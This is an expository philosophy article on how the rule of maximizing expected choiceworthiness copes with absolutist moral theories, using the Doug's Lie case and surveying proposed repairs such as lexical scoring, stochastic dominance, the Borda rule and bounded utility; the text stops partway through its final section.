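# The problem of absolutist theories for maximizing expected choiceworthiness

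## The calculation, and why one absolute prohibition decides it

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is a rule for making decisions when you are unsure which moral theory is true. A person who follows it works out how strongly each theory favours each option, weights the result by how likely the theory is, and picks the option with the highest weighted average. The rule has a well-known problem with absolutist theories, which hold that some kinds of act are wrong whatever the consequences. It is natural to represent such a wrong as minus infinity, which stays infinite when multiplied by a small probability. A person who follows MEC would therefore have to obey an absolutist theory even if they thought it almost certainly false. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020), a book-length defence of MEC, discusses this objection using a case called Doug's Lie.

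### The formula and its appeal

A person can know all the relevant facts and still be morally uncertain. MacAskill and colleagues describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice may know exactly what the nets would do and still not know whether she has to give up the meal, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

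Her credence in a theory is her degree of belief that it is true, a number from 0 to 1. An option's choiceworthiness according to a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. According to utilitarianism, the most choiceworthy act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being. Deontologists hold that an act can be wrong because it breaches a duty, even when it has the best results. Many accept that a large enough benefit can override the duty, but absolutists hold that no benefit can. On some readings, Immanuel Kant was an absolutist about lying, and the twentieth-century philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe was one about killing the innocent.

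Write P(T) for the credence in a theory T, and CW(A) for the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. For theories T₁ to Tₙ, the expected choiceworthiness of A is

EC(A) = P(T₁) × CW₁(A) + P(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

and MEC is the instruction to choose the option with the highest EC. The philosopher Makins, in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of a lottery winner with credence 0.4 in an impartial theory and 0.6 in a theory that puts family first. On the impartial theory, giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to relatives 10. On the family theory the charity is worth 40 and the relatives 60. The charity's expected choiceworthiness is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and the relatives' is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. The winner should give to the charity, despite thinking the other theory more likely.

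As that result shows, MEC appeals to people because it is sensitive to stakes. Its simplest rival, My Favourite Theory, is the rule that people should follow whichever theory they find most probable. In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden, who also rejects MEC, objects that someone might be 51% confident that an act is slightly better than the alternative and 49% confident that it is monstrous, and under this rule they should still do it. Under MEC, the right choice can also be a compromise that is not best on any theory. In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) imagines a doctor with one dose of a drug, a human patient and two sick chimpanzees. The doctor is evenly split on whether chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing or for as much as human welfare. Giving the human the whole dose scores 100 on the first view and 0 on the second, for an expected value of 50; giving it all to the chimpanzees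 scores 0 and 200, for an expected value of 100; and splitting it scores 99 and 199, for an expected value of 149. Under MEC the doctor should therefore split the dose, which is second best on both views and plainly sensible.

These sums make the substantial assumption that a point of choiceworthiness on one theory equals a point on another. Philosophers call such a claim an intertheoretic comparison. Multiplying all of utilitarianism's numbers by a thousand doesn't change how a utilitarian ranks acts, but it can reverse MEC's verdict. Ross (2006), in *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, proposed inferring such comparisons from which choices are rational. In a passage that Hedden quotes, the choice is between veal and a vegetarian wrap. Saying that the difference matters a hundred times as much on Peter Singer's theory as on traditional morality means, among other things, that one should order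 the wrap if and only if one's credence in Singer's theory exceeds 0.01. Hedden finds this circular, since MEC was meant to supply such verdicts. The proposal still helps explain what the numbers mean, and it bears directly on the infinite case.

### Doug's Lie

Doug can save ten people by telling a lie that mildly harms someone else. He is nearly certain that utilitarianism is true, and has a very small credence in an absolutist theory on which nobody may ever lie. On utilitarianism, saving ten people rather than none is worth 10 and the lie costs 0.01, so lying scores 9.99 against 0 for refraining. The absolutist also thinks it good to save lives, and better to save more of them, but no number of lives makes the lie permissible. MacAskill and colleagues set out the objection with these figures, to which the last column adds the result:

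| | Utilitarianism (99%) | Absolutism (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | +9.99 | −∞ | −∞ |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected choiceworthiness of lying is 0.99 × 9.99 + 0.01 × (−∞), which is minus infinity. On this calculation, Doug should let ten people die, even though he thinks the absolutist theory has only a 1% chance of being true. Lowering that chance to one in a million changes nothing, because any positive number times minus infinity is still minus infinity. The result would be the same if lying saved ten billion people, because their lives would add only a finite amount.

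Suppose the theory instead held that the lie is very wrong but only finitely so, with a score of −W after counting the lives saved. Lying would then win if 0.99 × 9.99 were greater than 0.01 × W, which means if W were below about 989. This limit rises as Doug's credence in the theory falls, to about 9,980 at a credence of 0.1% and nearly 10 million at one in a million. Credence and stakes trade off against each other, as the formula is meant to allow. If the wrong is infinite, lying loses at any credence above zero, however small.

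If, as in Ross's gloss on comparisons, a ratio of 100 between the stakes corresponds to a threshold credence of about one in a hundred, then a ratio of a million corresponds to about one in a million, and an infinite ratio to no threshold. Entering −∞ in the table therefore means accepting that Doug should refrain from lying however small the credence in the prohibition. Someone who is sure that Doug should lie has a reason to question that entry as well as the formula, which is why several of the proposed repairs begin by scoring the prohibition differently.

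### Infinities on both sides

The table yields a verdict, though an absurd one, only because it includes just two theories. Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which it is absolutely wrong to let people die when one could save them, and on that theory refraining scores −∞. Both options then have an expected choiceworthiness of −∞, so MEC ranks neither above the other. This holds even if Doug finds the ban on lying a million times more plausible than the absolute duty to rescue, or the reverse.

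Suppose Doug also has a small credence that lying to save a life is infinitely right. The expected choiceworthiness of lying is then undefined, because the sum contains both +∞ and −∞, and ∞ − ∞ has no value. MacAskill and colleagues think that real people are always in this position, since every option is infinitely wrong on some theory that deserves more than zero credence and infinitely right on another. If so, MEC never recommends anything, which is why they write that the problem "simply breaks MEC". This is a more serious problem than the one Doug's Lie was meant to illustrate.

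Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, calls this breakdown infinitarian paralysis, a phrase from Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011). Bostrom worries that the universe may contain infinitely many happy and unhappy people, in which case theories that add up value seem to imply that all choices are equally good. In Doug's case, the infinities come from the moral theories themselves rather than from cosmology.

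If infinite values defeat the averaging, an obvious fix is for Doug to ignore their size and choose the option with the greatest probability of +∞ minus the probability of −∞. He can then rank his options again. If he gives 1% to the ban on lying and 0.9% to the absolute duty to rescue, lying scores −0.01 and refraining −0.009, so he refrains. But the remaining 98.1% of his credence, all of it in utilitarianism, has played no part. Baker illustrates the problem with a choice among three prospects. The first two each carry a tiny chance of +∞, an even tinier chance of −∞, and a near certainty of an enormous but finite amount of extreme suffering. The third guarantees an astronomically large but finite amount of whatever is best in life. The revised rule requires choosing the first or the second, because finite outcomes count for nothing once infinite ones are available. Baker calls this intolerable,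 and adds that even if the rule gave sensible verdicts in practice, it would give them for the wrong reason.

### Ross's objection and its names

MacAskill and colleagues credit Ross with raising the problem first, and *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt 2019) cites the closing pages of the same article in its list of the main criticisms of MEC. According to Hedden, Ross himself used this way of reasoning to argue that people may set aside, in deliberation, theories on which their choice matters little, because such theories barely affect which option ranks highest. The objection relies on the same mechanism, since a theory with high enough stakes dominates the sum.

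Writers use different names for this. Makins reports that Ross used "fanaticism" for the finite case and "ultrafanaticism" for the infinite one, while MacAskill and colleagues use "swamping" for the finite case and "fanaticism" for the infinite. Their chapter opens with a looser definition of fanaticism, which covers any theory that posits huge amounts of value. Baker distinguishes finite fanaticism from infinitarian paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines fanaticism without infinities, as the claim that for any sure thing, however good, and any probability, however small, there is a finite prize so large that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the sure thing. The definition has a matching clause for bad outcomes.

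Swamping happens in a particular decision, when a theory with very low credence determines the verdict because the stakes on it are so much higher, whereas fanaticism is a property of a decision rule under which arbitrarily small probabilities can determine the verdict if the stakes are large enough. Both can occur with finite values. The rising ceiling on W shows that MEC is fanatical, since for any credence in absolutism, however low, there is a finite W at which Doug should refrain under MEC.

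Hedden gives an example of finite swamping that involves no prohibition. Someone is unsure whether total or average happiness matters, and could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion at the expense of halving average happiness. If the total view scores a world by its total and the average view by its average, MEC favours the larger population unless the person is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Rescaling one view's values relative to the other's could remove that result, but no finite rescaling makes a difference when one theory assigns an infinite wrong and the other assigns only finite values.

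### Leaving the theory out

One of Ross's two replies was "to endorse the Pascalian conclusion, however counterintuitive it may seem at first", which here means that Doug should refrain. "Pascalian" refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that any chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to bet on God. MacAskill and colleagues answer that in any realistic case there is no conclusion to endorse, because the expectations are undefined. Their answer is decisive against the plain formula with infinite values, but it does not refute Ross's reply for finite stakes, where MEC still ranks the options, even if oddly.

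The reply has some support when the stakes are finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument in which one act is certain to benefit a random member of a group of n people by one unit. Another act has a 1-in-n chance of benefiting everyone in the group by slightly more than one unit, and otherwise does nothing. Each person has the same chance of gaining from either act but would gain more from the second, so the second seems better for everyone. Yet if n is very large, the second act will almost certainly achieve nothing. The argument shows that the fanatical choice is not always foolish, but it establishes only a weak form of fanaticism without further premises, and it concerns uncertain outcomes rather than uncertain theories.

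According to Baker, people who accepted the conclusion would have to treat finding the most plausible high-stakes theories as a top priority. Their search would lead them beyond philosophy into comparative religion and mysticism, towards theories with ever larger infinities. They would then have to live by whichever theory won, or live in permanent conflict with their own judgement.

Ross's other reply is that if Doug ends up obeying a wildly fanatical theory, his mistake was to give it a "positive, non-infinitesimal degree of credence". (An infinitesimal is a quantity above zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number.) MacAskill and colleagues also think absolutism is false, but they reject this reply. On the standard account of credence, giving a claim credence 0 means being certain that no evidence could ever change one's mind about it, because updating multiplies the old credence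 by some factor, and zero times anything is zero. Yet it is easy to imagine evidence for absolutism. All of one's intellectual peers might come to accept it after long reflection, or God might announce that it is true.

Giving the absolutist theory an infinitesimal credence does little better. Standard Bayesian theory represents credences as real-number probabilities, and no positive real number is infinitesimal. Even if we allow infinitesimals, so low a credence seems overconfident when philosophers as eminent as Kant and Anscombe may have held the view. This defense of MEC also works only if rationality requires everyone to dismiss the theory, since the problem returns for anyone who can reasonably give it even one chance in a billion.

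A more recent proposal uses knowledge-first decision theory, which lets people leave out of their calculations any possibility that they know to be false, even if their credence in it is above zero. This works well against Pascal's mugger, a stranger who promises to create an astronomical amount of value in return for someone's wallet. The target knows that the mugger is lying, so they can leave the promise out of the calculation and keep the wallet. To protect MEC in the same way, Doug would have to know that every theory capable of swamping the rest is false. Baker denies that anyone knows this, arguing that claiming to know that all absolutist theories are false would be as overconfident as giving them credence 0.

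Ruling out absolutist theories would not be enough either. MacAskill and colleagues hold that all theories measure choiceworthiness on one common scale, so for any theory and any number k there is a second theory with the same structure and k times the stakes. They call the second theory an amplification of the first. Utilitarianism amplified a trillion times ranks every act as utilitarianism does, and for the same reasons. Baker points out that the usual grounds for preferring one moral theory to another, such as plausible verdicts, good explanations and simplicity, therefore cannot favor a theory over its amplifications. That leaves only raw intuition about how much morality matters, which seems too weak for us to know that all the large amplifications are false.

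Baker adds an argument from the philosopher Timothy Williamson's work on knowledge. A person who glances at a hall of exactly fifty people and judges that it holds at least fifty does not know this, because they could easily have judged the same with forty-nine. Likewise, someone who rejects an amplification that only just counts as fanatical would have rejected one that falls just short, for the same mistaken reason. This second argument applies only to theories near the borderline. Someone might still know that the trillionfold version is false, just as they might know at a glance that the hall does not hold a thousand people, so the case depends mainly on the first argument.

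Amplified theories can also make expectations undefined again, even if no theory assigns an infinite value. Suppose Doug divides half of his credence among ever larger versions of utilitarianism. He gives half of that half to the version with double the stakes, a quarter to the version with four times the stakes, an eighth to the version with eight times the stakes, and so on forever. Each version adds the same amount to the expected choiceworthiness of lying, so the total is infinite. If he divides the other half in the same way among versions of a theory on which the lie is finitely wrong, that total is minus infinity, and the expected choiceworthiness of lying is again undefined. Excluding every theory that assigns an infinite value would not prevent this. Doug would need some reason for his credence to fall faster than the stakes rise.

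## How to represent an absolute prohibition

Even if Doug cannot dismiss the absolutist theory, he can question whether −∞ is the right way to represent its prohibition. Philosophers have proposed several alternatives. Some only fix the arithmetic, while others change what Doug should do.

### Infinite scores and lexical pairs

*Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* (Colyvan, Cox and Steele 2010) turns the infinite score into a general model. It assigns −∞ to any absolutely prohibited act, +∞ to any absolutely obligatory one, and finite values to everything else. The model gives the right verdicts when people know exactly what they are doing, since no finite benefit makes up for −∞. It need not describe how absolutists think. Tarsney reports in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* that Colyvan, Cox and Steele accept that a Kantian's reason for not lying isn't some infinite negative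 quantity in the lie.

Scoring a death at −∞ causes problems when outcomes are uncertain. Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor choosing among three drugs, each of which will cure a fatal disease. The first has a 20% chance of killing the patient, the second a 1% chance, and the third a one in 100 million chance. If a death scores −∞, each drug has an expected value of −∞, so the doctor has no reason to prefer the third drug to the first. For the same reason, two deaths count as no worse than one.

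Surreal numbers avoid this because they include infinite numbers that obey ordinary arithmetic, along with the real numbers. If ω is an infinite surreal number, then 2ω is twice as large, 0.01ω is a hundredth as large but still exceeds every real number, and ω − ω is 0. Suppose Doug has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 0.9% in an absolute duty to rescue, and violating either scores −ω. The infinite part of lying's expected choiceworthiness is −0.01ω and that of refraining is −0.009ω, so he should refrain. Using −∞ gave him no answer, but this one depends on how bad one infinite wrong is relative to the other. If failing to rescue scored −2ω, refraining would come to −0.018ω and he should lie. Either way, his 98.1% credence in utilitarianism matters only if the infinite parts cancel exactly.

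Lexical pairs can also represent an absolute prohibition, without infinite numbers. Each option gets two scores, and the second matters only when options tie on the first. The doctor's drugs score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), so the third is best. Doug's lie scores (0, 9.99) on utilitarianism and (−1, 10) on absolutism. Averaging each score separately, weighted by his credence in each theory, gives (−0.01, 9.99) for lying and (0, 0) for refraining, so he should refrain. This would hold even if his credence in absolutism were one in a billion, because the first score for lying would still be below zero.

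Lee-Stronach defends absolutism in *Morality, Uncertainty* and acknowledges that, on this approach, any prospect of doing right, however slight, takes priority over any prospect of doing good. The paper justifies this by arguing that the value of helping people depends on not wronging anyone in the process. That gives an absolutist a reason to rank options this way, but Doug is 99% sure that the value of saving ten lives has no such condition, and the pairs impose it on him anyway.

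Smith's remedy is to let people ignore risks below some small threshold. This makes it acceptable to drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache pills despite a tiny chance of killing someone on the way. The threshold would have to be above 1% to help Doug. The doctor could then ignore the second drug's 1% chance of killing the patient and choose it over the third.

### What an absolutist can think about risk

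All these representations, combined with averaging, forbid any risk of a violation unless the alternative carries a comparable risk. It is not obvious that absolutists should accept this, because "never lie" forbids statements one knows to be lies but doesn't settle whether one may make a statement that has a 1% chance of being a lie.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three policies an absolutist might adopt and argues that none of them works. An absolutist who tolerates no risk can hardly do anything, since almost any act might break a forgotten promise. If the absolutist tolerates every risk short of certainty, the prohibition never rules anything out, because nobody is ever completely certain that an act violates it. The third policy sets a threshold and forbids an act only if it is likely enough to be a violation.

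Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, object to the threshold with a case about two skiers. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and a marksman can stop each skier only by shooting him dead. The marksman thinks it right to kill deliberate attackers but absolutely wrong to kill innocent people, and does not know whether the skiers realize what they are doing. Suppose the threshold is 10% and each skier has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. The marksman may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so shooting both is forbidden. This violates a principle Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not one does the other, then doing both is appropriate. Courts face the same problem, because any system that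 convicts on less than certainty will eventually punish an innocent person.

A threshold can also seem arbitrary, since it is unclear why it should be 10% rather than 9%. Tarsney answers this objection with stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of choiceworthiness, and more likely to reach at least one. This makes choosing the dominated option hard to defend.

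In Tarsney's example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend, Petunia, paint her house at the same time. Keeping a binding promise counts as +∞ and breaking one as −∞. Otherwise the game is worth 20 and painting 5. At a credence of 0.5 in the promise, the case looks like this:

| | Binding promise (0.5) | No binding promise (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Help Petunia | +∞ | +5 |
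| Go to the game | −∞ | +20 |

Helping is certain to be worth at least 5, while the game has only a 50% chance of that. Both have a 50% chance of being worth at least 20, and only helping can be worth +∞. Helping therefore dominates. If the credence in the promise drops to 0.49, the game has a 51% chance of being worth at least 20 and helping only 49%, so neither option dominates. The structure of the choice determines this threshold of 0.5, so nobody has to set it. It falls to 0.4 if the home team has a one-in-three chance of losing, which would make the game worth −10.

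Tarsney holds that the argument works equally well when the doubt is purely moral, for instance when the person certainly agreed to help but was on strong painkillers at the time, so it should apply to Doug. If refraining from the lie is worth +∞ under absolutism, refraining dominates only once his credence in absolutism reaches 0.5. At a credence of 1%, neither option dominates, and he may lie. But it is odd to score refraining that highly, because keeping a promise fulfils a duty, whereas someone who merely avoids lying has not obviously achieved anything of infinite worth. If refraining scores 0, as in the original table, neither option dominates at any credence strictly between 0 and 1. Refraining is certain to be worth at least 0, which lying is not, but only lying can be worth 9.99, so Doug could lie without choosing a dominated option even if he were 99% sure of absolutism.

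Dominance removes the swamping because it rules out very few options. It permits Doug to lie or to refrain, although he is nearly certain that refraining would let ten people die for nothing. Tarsney tentatively believes that rationality requires only avoiding dominated options, but admits that this is implausible at first sight. This view would also permit a judge to pass a sentence that has a 49% chance of punishing an innocent person. Tarsney has shown elsewhere that if people are also unsure about other things that affect how choiceworthy their options are, the threshold can fall arbitrarily close to zero, and it then depends on what would be lost by refraining. Doug's 1% credence might then be enough to require him to refrain, though the ten lives would count against that.

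Tarsney replies to the skier example that deontologists should assess each choice separately and should not assign an overall choiceworthiness to a combination of choices. The marksman may then shoot both skiers. But suppose only a single bullet through both skiers will stop them. The marksman then faces one choice, with a 17% chance of killing someone innocent, and may not shoot. Tarsney admits that it is very counterintuitive for the answer to depend on whether the skiers could have been shot separately, but thinks that absolutists have no better alternative.

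An absolutist can also tolerate some risk without giving up either averaging or finite numbers. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) defends absolutism within orthodox expected utility theory by letting each additional lesser good add less value. Suppose that on Doug's absolutist theory the first life saved is worth 1, the second a half, the third a quarter and so on, so that no number of lives is worth as much as 2. If a lie is worth −200, no number of lives can justify a known lie, but an act that saves enough lives can still be right if its chance of being a lie is below about 1%. On this theory Doug's lie scores about −198, and its expected choiceworthiness is 0.99 × 9.99 − 0.01 × 198, or about 7.9, so he should lie. He should refrain only if the theory values a lie below about −991, which would mean tolerating a risk of lying of no more than about 0.2%.

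This version gives Doug the intuitive answer without changing MEC, but the tenth person's life adds only 1/512 as much as the first. Smith objects that such schemes give different weight to different people's well-being. Lee-Stronach would reply that good done by wronging someone is worth less than the same good done innocently. But it is hard to see why the tenth life should lose so much more of its value than the first.

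### Treating absolutism as a mere ranking

MacAskill and colleagues regard fanaticism as a problem for decision theory in general, since even a small chance of an infinitely good heaven raises it too. Their main reply is that whatever solves the problem in decision theory will probably solve it for moral uncertainty. They add two replies that apply only to moral uncertainty, and both change how Doug represents absolutism.

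One way to represent an absolute prohibition is to treat the theory that contains it as ordinal, meaning that it ranks options without saying how far apart they are. Kant's view may be an example. It ranks murder as worse than lying and lying as worse than failing to help, but it makes no sense to ask which gap is larger. A utilitarian can compare such gaps by ranking gambles. Someone who is indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 50% chance of saving two must think the second life adds as much as the first. This method works only for theories that satisfy certain axioms, including continuity, which requires that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. Kant's ethics violates continuity because no chance of a benefit, however high, makes up for a risk of the worst kind of wrong.

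Absolutism's violation of continuity does not show that it is merely ordinal. Smith points out that a ranking can violate continuity, satisfy the other standard axioms and still have a lexical representation, in which the sizes of differences within each component are meaningful. An absolutist who thinks two lies are twice as bad as one, and a 2% risk of lying is twice as bad as a 1% risk, is judging how much worse one option is than another as well as which is worse.

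MacAskill and colleagues use the Borda rule from voting theory to combine ordinal theories. An option's Borda score on a theory is the number of options it beats on that theory minus the number that beat it. One multiplies each of an option's scores by the credence in the corresponding theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total.

They illustrate the Borda rule with a judge who is confident that a murder defendant is innocent, while a crowd outside will riot and kill people if he goes free. She can convict him, order a retrial or acquit him. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks these options in that order, 34% in one that ranks the retrial first and conviction last, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first and conviction last. Conviction scores 2 on the first theory and −2 on each of the others, so its total, weighted by credence, is −0.6. Acquittal totals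 −0.08 and the retrial 0.68. Under My Favourite Theory she would convict an innocent man because the theory that favours conviction has the highest credence, at only 35%. Under the Borda rule she orders the retrial, which every theory ranks first or second.

Doug has only two options. Lying scores 1 on utilitarianism and −1 on absolutism, so its total is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. Refraining totals −0.98, so Doug should lie. Utilitarianism is not an ordinal theory, so the full method first rescales its values to have the same variance as the absolutist's Borda scores, but with two options the verdict is the same.

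The method gives this answer because it ignores the stakes. Lying would score 0.98 whether it saved ten lives, saved ten billion lives or spared one person a headache. If Doug were 51% confident in absolutism, he would have to let ten billion people die, and at 49% he could lie to prevent the headache. With two options and two theories, the Borda rule is equivalent to My Favourite Theory, so it faces Hedden's objection to that view. The proposal also covers only absolutist theories that are in fact ordinal. Doug should presumably give some credence to a theory on which lying is infinitely worse than letting people die, and treating Kant's theory as ordinal doesn't solve the problem that theory raises.

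### Agreeing about the lie instead of the lives

The original table assumes that utilitarians and absolutists agree about the value of a life, which makes the lie infinitely worse on absolutism than on utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues' other reply is that the two theories might agree about the lie instead. Absolutism still ranks honesty infinitely above saving a life, but now because a life counts for infinitely less than it does on utilitarianism. They find the original comparison more intuitive, but think Doug should divide his credence between the two. This gives him two versions of utilitarianism:

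| Theory | Score for lying | Score for refraining |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism-1 | (0, 9.9) | (0, 0) |
| Utilitarianism-2 | (99, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Absolutism (credence 1%) | (−1, 10) | (0, 0) |

Utilitarianism-1 gives lives the same value as absolutism does, so its scores go in the second component. Utilitarianism-2 gives the lie the same value as absolutism does, so the lie lowers the first component by 1 on both theories. If Doug's credence is c in Utilitarianism-2 and a in absolutism, the first component is 99c − a for lying and 0 for refraining. Doug should therefore lie if c is at least 1/99 of a, since the second component favours lying when the first components are tied. With 1% credence in absolutism, he needs about 0.01% in Utilitarianism-2.

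These figures would be right if the lie had a disvalue of 0.1 for a utilitarian, but Doug's lie has a disvalue of 0.01. Ten lives are therefore worth 1,000 such lies, not 100, and subtracting the lie itself leaves 999, not 99. The entries should be 999 for Utilitarianism-2 and 9.99 for Utilitarianism-1, and the condition becomes one-999th. The error makes the proposal look slightly weaker than it is.

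The more serious worry is that one theory still swamps the others, but now it is Utilitarianism-2 instead of absolutism. The first components decide everything unless they tie, so Utilitarianism-1 hardly matters even if it has 98% of Doug's credence. Suppose he were instead 99% sure of absolutism and gave the remaining 1% to Utilitarianism-2. The first component of lying would be 0.01 × 999 − 0.99 = 9, so he would have to lie despite being almost certain that lying is never permissible. In the original case, Doug gets the right answer only because Utilitarianism-2 happens to agree with him.

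This answer is also unstable. Doug could give a little credence to a second absolutist theory, which values lives as highly as Utilitarianism-2 does but values honesty infinitely more. Representing that theory would require a third component, ahead of the other two, and refraining would again rank higher.

MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge another problem, which they credit to Tarsney. If their common scale for all theories rules out choiceworthiness with more than one dimension, the proposal makes sense only on some other metaethical view.

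### Scoring options by desire

Makins thinks the mistake is to take the scores from the moral theories at all. In place of the choiceworthiness of an option on a theory, he uses its desirability to the agent on the supposition that the theory is true, written d(A|T). Expected desirability then has the same form as expected choiceworthiness:

ED(A) = P(T₁) × d(A|T₁) + … + P(Tₙ) × d(A|Tₙ)

This method works even for theories that supply no numbers. Someone deciding whether to tell a friend that the friend sings badly can suppose that the commandment against false witness is absolute, and ask how much they would then want to avoid lying. Their answer reflects whatever else they care about, including the friend's feelings and their own interests. They also don't need to compare the units of different theories, because every score measures the strength of one person's desires.

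Doug can do the same. Suppose his desires match the utilitarian scores if utilitarianism is true, and lying has a desirability of −200 for him if absolutism is true. Then lying has an expected desirability of 0.99 × 9.99 − 0.01 × 200, or about 7.9, and he should lie. The stakes still matter, because a stronger aversion to lying could reverse the result. But instrumental rationality, the rationality of choosing means to one's ends, doesn't require his aversion to be infinite just because lying is infinitely wrong according to absolutism.

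The obvious objection is that a fully conscientious Doug would still face swamping. If he would care about the lie exactly as much as absolutism implies he should, his score for it is −∞. Makins accepts this, and also accepts that swamping follows from strong motivational internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily provide overriding motivation. It does not follow from weaker forms, on which moral judgements always motivate but other considerations can outweigh them. He replies that swamping would then affect only people with very unusual desires, and that it is not clear why they should not act on such extreme desires.

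That is reasonable advice for someone who balances morality against other things, but MacAskill and colleagues designed MEC for morally conscientious people, who want above all to do what is right. If Doug is such a person, he can avoid the infinite score only by deciding in advance to care less about lying than he believes he should if absolutism is true.

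## Which rule to use for combining the theories

If rescoring the prohibition does not settle Doug's case, the problem may be the averaging. Averaging causes the same trouble in Pascal's Wager, the argument for betting on God, where the uncertainty is about facts. MacAskill and colleagues expect one solution to work for both moral and factual uncertainty, so they do not count fanaticism as a special problem for MEC. They admit that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution.

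This defends MEC only if its rivals have the same problem, and Baker notes that several don't. For example, someone who simply follows the theory they find most likely never multiplies a probability by a payoff. It is also unclear whether decision theorists' proposed solutions work when the uncertainty is about morality.

### Bounded utility

Some decision theorists avoid Pascal's Wager by putting a finite upper limit on how much utility any outcome can have. One could likewise insist that choiceworthiness is bounded on every moral theory. Baker replies that it is plainly unbounded on some theories, such as total utilitarianism, where each additional happy life adds as much value as the last. A bounded version of utilitarianism is possible, but it is a separate theory, and the problem remains for anyone who gives the unbounded version some credence. MacAskill and colleagues add that a bounded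 theory makes the value of an act depend oddly on facts about the past.

Baker thinks it more promising to leave the theories alone and put the bound in the rule. Doug would convert each choiceworthiness score x into a utility, using for example

U(x) = 100 · tanh(x/100)

and then maximize expected utility. The tanh curve is nearly straight around zero and flattens out in both directions, so U never goes above 100 or below −100. On utilitarianism, the lie's score of 9.99 becomes about 9.96. On absolutism, −∞ becomes −100. Lying therefore has an expected utility of 0.99 × 9.96 − 0.01 × 100, or about 8.9, against 0 for refraining, and Doug should lie. Absolutism prevails only if his credence in it is above roughly 9%.

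That looks like the right kind of answer, but it depends on where the limit is set. If the limit is 1,000 instead of 100, the expected choiceworthiness of lying is 0.99 × 9.99 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −0.1, and Doug should refrain. The only reason the case gives for choosing 100 is that it produces the verdict most people want.

The flat parts of the curve cause another problem. In an example of Baker's, one act scores 100,000 on a theory with 49% credence and nothing on its rival, while the other scores nothing on the first theory and 10,000 on the rival, which has 51% credence. The first act has an expected choiceworthiness of 49,000 and the second 5,100. But with a limit of 100, both scores are so close to the limit that the bounded rule gives 49 against 51 and picks the second act. A higher limit would fix this example, but the problem would return with larger numbers. With a limit of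 100, the rule also implies that one should take a certain 1,000 over a 99.99% chance of a trillion. And it implies that one should accept a 99.99% chance of losing a trillion rather than a certain loss of 1,000, because the gamble leaves a 0.01% chance of losing nothing.

### Small probabilities and the case for fanaticism

Doug could instead treat sufficiently small credences as zero. As with Smith's threshold for risks, the cutoff would have to be above 1% to help him. Baker lists several objections to such rules. The simplest is that anyone who ignores tiny chances must treat a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near certainty of winning a penny as a free penny. With moral theories, the result also depends on how one counts them. Ten slightly different bans on lying, each with a credence of 0.5%, could all fall below a cutoff that a single ban with a credence of 5% would exceed.

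Another option is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which adjusts probabilities to reflect how cautious a person is. A cautious person might square the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, so that a coin toss for 10 units or nothing is worth 2.5 instead of 5. Baker objects that high enough stakes will still outweigh everything else unless the adjustment reduces small probabilities to zero, in which case the objections to ignoring them apply again. In Doug's case, this kind of caution makes the problem worse. If the lie scores −W on absolutism, squaring the 99% chance of avoiding that outcome means that he may lie only if W is below about 492, compared with about 989 under MEC.

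Some philosophers argue for accepting fanaticism because every repair has drawbacks. Suppose that it is always worth giving up a thousandth of one's chance of success to make the prize a million times larger. About 20,700 such trades turn a certainty into a chance of one in a billion, so if each trade is an improvement, the final gamble must be better than the original certain prize. To avoid this conclusion, one has to refuse at least one of the trades. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) counts that refusal as the first of several drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism. Another is having to rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently, or else be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. A third is letting one's ranking depend on remote events that the choice cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt.

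Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have argued that every way of handling uncertainty is reckless (here, fanatical), too timid, or intransitive, meaning that it can rank A above B and B above C but C above A. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an early version of this result from Beckstead's 2013 thesis. The bounded rule is too timid, since it favors keeping a certain 1,000 over exchanging it for a near-certain trillion.

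These arguments make fanaticism about finite stakes defensible, but they concern gambles whose outcomes are all valued on one scale. Whether moral theories share such a scale is part of the dispute.

### Being unsure which rule is right

Baker raises a further problem for the bounded rule. A person who is unsure about morality should presumably also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty. In the following example, the person has 99.999% credence in the moderate theory and 0.001% in the high-stakes theory. The last two columns show how each rule scores the two acts.

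| | Moderate theory | High-stakes theory | MEC | Bounded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9.97 |
| Second act | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 5 |

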